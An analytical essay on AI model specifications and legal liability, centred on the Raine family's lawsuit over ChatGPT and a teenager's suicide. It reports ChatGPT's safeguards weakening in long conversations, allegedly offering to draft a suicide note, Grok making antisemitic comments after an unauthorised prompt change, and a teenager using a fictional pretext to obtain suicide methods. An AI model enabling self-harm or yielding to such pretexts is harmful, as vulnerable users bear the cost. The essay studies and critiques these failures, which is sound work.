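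Safeguards can also become less reliable in long conversations. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned that when a conversation becomes too long to process, ChatGPT may drop older parts without the user knowing. A model could then follow every rule and still miss a warning sign from an hour earlier. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* also quotes a post, published on the day they sued, in which OpenAI said its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges. OpenAI said ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline at first but give an answer that breaches its safeguards many messages later.

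People can also change a model's behaviour after training. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, published by the research organisation GovAI, cites the chatbot Grok, which made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its background instructions.

OpenAI calls its specification a target and usually writes it to describe behaviour it expects its models to reach within three months. The text is therefore good evidence of what the company wanted, but weaker evidence of what its model did on a particular day.

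### How often models comply

In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) divided the Model Spec into 225 clauses and used 596 short conversations to test whether the company's models followed them. GPT-5 Thinking, itself an OpenAI model, graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o, the model in the San Francisco cases, complied in 72 per cent of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent.

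GPT-4o's score does not mean that it gave dangerous answers 28 per cent of the time, because many clauses have nothing to do with safety. One test checks whether a chatbot writes three haiku at a user's request after an operator has told it to reply with only one. Guo and Wolfe also tested GPT-4o against rules that OpenAI had changed since training it. They advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the tests are not weighted by importance. The suite has fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to establish how reliably a model follows any one rule. It also left out adversarial prompts, so it provides little evidence of how models respond to users who disguise their intentions.

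In *SpecEval* (2025), independent researchers compared 16 models from six companies. They had a model write prompts for individual statements in the specifications, collected each model's responses, and had other models judge whether the responses complied. One check was whether a company's model satisfies the company's own specification when judged by the company's own model. That is a modest standard, yet the study found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent between providers. A model used as a judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging, so a pass on this check is weaker evidence than a failure.

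Some failures come from the specification itself. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to prioritise one value over another, and collected answers from twelve leading models. Where the models disagreed most, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common. The researchers traced some of this to contradictory principles and ambiguous wording. Better training can't make a model comply with incompatible requirements. Because the researchers chose scenarios that force a conflict, their results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

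None of these studies reproduces months of intimate conversation, and that gap appears to matter. According to figures that the Raines' complaint takes from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent when OpenAI tested it on requests for self-harm instructions one prompt at a time, but 73.5 per cent in tests with several rounds of messages.

Small error rates also accumulate. Suppose a model responds safely to 99.9 per cent of messages, and a user in crisis sends 300 in a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply that day is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. Real errors probably cluster, which would spare some users and expose others to many bad replies. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking covers multi-turn conversations about mental health, but it gives the share of individual messages that comply, which can be very high even when many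 long conversations contain a failure. Before that release, OpenAI also piloted a better check, which used past conversations with identifying details removed to estimate how the new model would behave with real users.

### Who the specifications hold responsible

A specification is written for a model and its developers, but it can also include views on what users and operators should be responsible for. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) holds that a user who gives Claude false context to get help takes on part of the responsibility for any resulting harm. Operators must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so they take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude in their products. Whatever an operator decides, Claude should keep some protections for users, such as referring them to emergency services when a life is at risk.

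These passages have no legal force against users, who never agreed to them. They also divide responsibility between a person and a model, which is unusual. Nobody can sue Claude, so any blame left with Claude must in practice fall on Anthropic or an operator. The critics writing in Lawfare argue that the constitution barely specifies the implications for end users, while its language about Claude's character may encourage people to trust Claude. Users who trust a chatbot as a friend are unlikely to suspect that its developer has a position on when they are to blame.

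OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec mostly ranks instructions rather than assigning blame. Platform rules, including the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, come first, and neither operators nor users can override them. Operators' instructions come next, then users' instructions, then guidelines that context alone can override. If a user's intentions are unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should usually assume the best and help. OpenAI leaves some checking to the user. In its commentary on medical, legal and financial questions, it notes that ChatGPT carries a general disclaimer and that people should not rely solely on the model's response.

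The rules for teenagers give the user's explanation less weight. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals. CDO Magazine reports that the limits apply even when the user calls a prompt "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". The model also must not give advice that would help a teenager hide unsafe behaviour from parents. These rules are useful only if OpenAI recognises that the user is a teenager, and its age-prediction software may often fail to do so.

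In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made teen-safety rules that operators can add to their products, covering subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), OpenAI presents the rules as a starting point, not a guarantee of teen safety. Operators therefore still have to work out what else their users need.

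### A teenager who says it is for a story

Suppose a 16-year-old asks a chatbot how a character in a short story might kill himself, and wants the details to be accurate. There is no story, but the chatbot treats the request as genuine and answers it.

Anthropic's principle is reasonable as a judgement about blame. A pharmacist who fills a skilfully forged prescription is less at fault than one who hands over the drug without asking for a prescription. Someone who falsely claims to be a locksmith to learn how to open a neighbour's door deserves most of the blame for the burglary. A model that treated every explanation as a lie would also be useless to honest locksmiths and novelists. Anthropic's list of faults it wants Claude to avoid includes unnecessarily assuming bad intent and refusing to engage with clearly fictional scenarios.

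However, blame is a poor guide to what the chatbot should say, because it concerns who is responsible for a harm, not how likely the harm is. Suppose 1,000 teenagers send this request, of whom 950 are writing a story or are merely curious and 50 are thinking of killing themselves. If accurate details raise the risk of death for those 50 by one percentage point, answering everyone leads on average to one death for every 2,000 requests. All 50 lied, so each bears some responsibility on Anthropic's principle, but that doesn't lower the number of deaths.

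The locksmith example also differs because the liar harms somebody else, whereas a suicidal teenager who lies is the person the rule exists to protect. He also has less mature judgement than an adult. A jury may later assign him some of the fault, but that gives a developer no reason to let the model answer.

The constitution offers a better approach to this case. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic asks it to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and to choose the response that would work best for all of them. The 950 honest writers lose very little if the chatbot leaves out the suicide method, because a story about suicide needs a believable character and the grief of the people he leaves behind far more than it needs technical accuracy. The chatbot can help with both, and can ask the writer how he is doing. Refusing outright would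 be worse for the honest writers and might also end a conversation with one of the 50.

OpenAI recognised the weakness of unverified claims in another part of its February 2025 Model Spec. The model may not write political persuasion tailored to one person, even if a user asks it to change his own mind, because anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate. The same reasoning applies when a user claims that a question is for a story, and that claim deserves even less trust if he wrote about his own despair the day before.

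### The Raine family's account of the Model Spec

In October 2025, the Raines amended their lawsuit to allege that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on self-harm, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep people talking to ChatGPT. *Amended Complaint* (2025), a press summary from the family's side, says the new allegation changes the legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". OpenAI's documents are public and dated, so anyone can check what they required.

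| Version | Rule on self-harm | Instruction about staying in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | None in the passage the family quotes |
| May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm", as a rule | Should not change or quit the conversation, as a default |
| February 2025 | The same ban, at the highest level of authority | Should never change or quit the conversation, as a default |

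The complaint says the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm". The passage it quotes is narrower and covers only requests for certain kinds of content. A boy who writes that life feels pointless has not asked for content that promotes self-harm, although the word "depicts" in the passage is arguably broad enough to cover his message. Fortune (2023) described the same guidelines and reported that ChatGPT was supposed to decline inappropriate requests.

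The family is right that the May 2024 version introduced the instruction to stay in the conversation. But that version ranks the instruction below the ban on enabling self-harm, whereas the complaint says that staying became "the primary directive". Users and operators can override the instruction to stay, which is a default, but not the ban, which is a rule. The passage containing the default also refers the reader back to the ban.

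TIME describes the February 2025 change as the introduction of a list of disallowed content that left out self-harm. This is more accurate than the complaint's claim that OpenAI removed self-harm from the list, because the May 2024 version had no list of that name. OpenAI moved the ban to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations", but kept its wording and made it a platform rule. It also gave an example in which the model refuses to name painless methods of suicide. The family is therefore wrong to summarise the change as a downgrade of the ban to "take care". OpenAI did strengthen the instruction to stay in the conversation, by changing "should not" to "should never" and adding detailed advice on showing empathy.

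The complaint also alleges that the model's instructions were contradictory because it had to refuse suicide requests but could not ask whether a request was really about suicide. In the February 2025 text, the ban on asking about intent is in the section on illicit behaviour and covers questions asked to decide whether to refuse. The section on self-harm has no such ban. The May 2024 text told the model to ask clarifying questions when a request was very unclear.

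The instructions to stay in the conversation and not to enable self-harm are compatible in principle, just as crisis-line volunteers can stay on the phone while refusing to discuss methods. The family has a better argument about how the two instructions worked together in practice. If OpenAI knew that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations, then telling the model never to leave kept vulnerable users in the conversations where those safeguards were least reliable. That argument depends on when OpenAI learned of the weakness, which the Model Spec does not show.

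It is also uncertain whether either version shaped the model that Adam used, and finding out would require OpenAI's internal records. OpenAI stated in the May 2024 document that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", and it launched GPT-4o five days later. But parts of the document drew on guidance already used in training, so the instruction to stay may predate the document's publication.

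According to the family's summary, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day to 300 after February 2025, and the share of his chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 per cent in January to 17 per cent in April. The timing fits the allegation, but it would also fit a worsening crisis unrelated to the new text. One user's history can't separate the two explanations, though training records and data on many users might.

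If the quoted chats are accurate, the worst of them broke the rules in OpenAI's published Model Spec. Offering to draft a suicide note is hard to reconcile with the ban on enabling self-harm, and under the February 2025 version the model was also supposed to avoid normalising harmful behaviour. The Model Spec is therefore clearer evidence that ChatGPT failed to meet OpenAI's standard than that OpenAI chose these replies.

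### Chosen design, departure or promise

These two claims use a specification in different ways. A third treats it as a statement to the public.

If the model does what the specification asks, the developer can't easily call the behaviour an accident. In the Raines' case, the specification is strong evidence that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to continue conversations about suicide. The family would still have to prove that this was a defective design, and OpenAI can reply that clinicians may prefer continuing the conversation to a flat refusal. Choosing a rule is different from meaning to hurt anyone, but California allows punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety. Any warnings from staff who reviewed the specification could therefore matter more than its text.

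Courts often let juries see a defendant's internal safety rules, so a model's departure from its developer's own specification could be used as evidence against the developer. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court treated the police department's rules on emergency driving as evidence of what due care required. Such rules do not set the legal standard, because a company may ask more of itself than the law does. A specification can also show that the developer recognised a danger and thought a safer response was possible.

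A court would probably treat the departure as a question of design, though a claimant might compare it to a *manufacturing defect*. Such a defect exists when a product differs from its intended design, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The claimant then wouldn't need to propose a better design, and could cite the specification as a statement of the intended one. But a cracked bottle differs from the other bottles, while every user of a given model may be talking to identical copies. OpenAI could also argue that the specification described a target, not a finished product.

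In an account of its approach, OpenAI says the Model Spec contains public commitments, including that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time spent on the site. In a deception case, a state could cite any internal messages that celebrated longer sessions as evidence against that stated intention. A promise about intentions is easier to test in this way than a promise that the model will behave well, because OpenAI states openly that its models do not yet fully follow the document. Few parents will have read either statement, so a family that had to prove it relied on the promise would struggle.

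A company can use the same specification in its defence. A detailed specification, tests against it and a record of corrections are evidence of care, but they are persuasive only if the tests resemble real use.

Claimants have unusually good access to OpenAI's specification because the company keeps dated versions online. When it released the February 2025 version, OpenAI said it planned to publish new ones regularly in a public code archive but would stop announcing every update in a blog post, so people have to compare the versions themselves to notice a change. The February 2025 version called for "refusal or extra caution" in response to certain dangerous instructions. By 27 October, OpenAI (2025) had replaced this with "refusal or safe completion", which means helping only as far as is safe.

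### Whether lawsuits discourage publication

At the time of Chan's analysis, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published model specifications. Both have therefore given claimants more to quote than a competitor that publishes nothing. The Raines built their account of the Model Spec largely from documents that OpenAI had voluntarily published online. If their case leads to a large verdict, a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to keep its rules private.

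A company could also keep publishing its specification but say less in it. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance may lead developers to make their specifications vague or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve, and lists the effect of liability as an open question. Anthropic already says that it uses some narrower guidelines in training without publishing them widely. It has legitimate reasons for this, since publishing guidance on recognising particular jailbreaks would help the people who use them.

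Keeping a model specification secret gives a company less legal protection than it seems to, because once a lawsuit gets past its early stages, the claimant can usually demand the internal guidelines, along with drafts and emails that may look worse than a polished public document. A company that had no written rules about suicidal users would have to explain why not. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office, so they can choose only whether to publish them as well.

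Keeping documents private still helps a company in one respect. A family needs enough facts to file a convincing complaint before it can demand those documents, and a public specification supplies some of them. Publishing therefore probably increases the number of lawsuits a little. Legislators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to publish, and courts could reduce it by treating a departure from a specification as evidence of carelessness but never as proof. A developer could then set a standard above the legal minimum without being automatically liable whenever its model fell short.

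Developers also have a practical reason to avoid vague specifications. OpenAI wants its rules to be specific enough that one person can write an answer and another can tell whether it follows them. A model specification that only asks for caring behaviour would be hard to use against its developer in court, but the developer's own staff could not test a model against it either.
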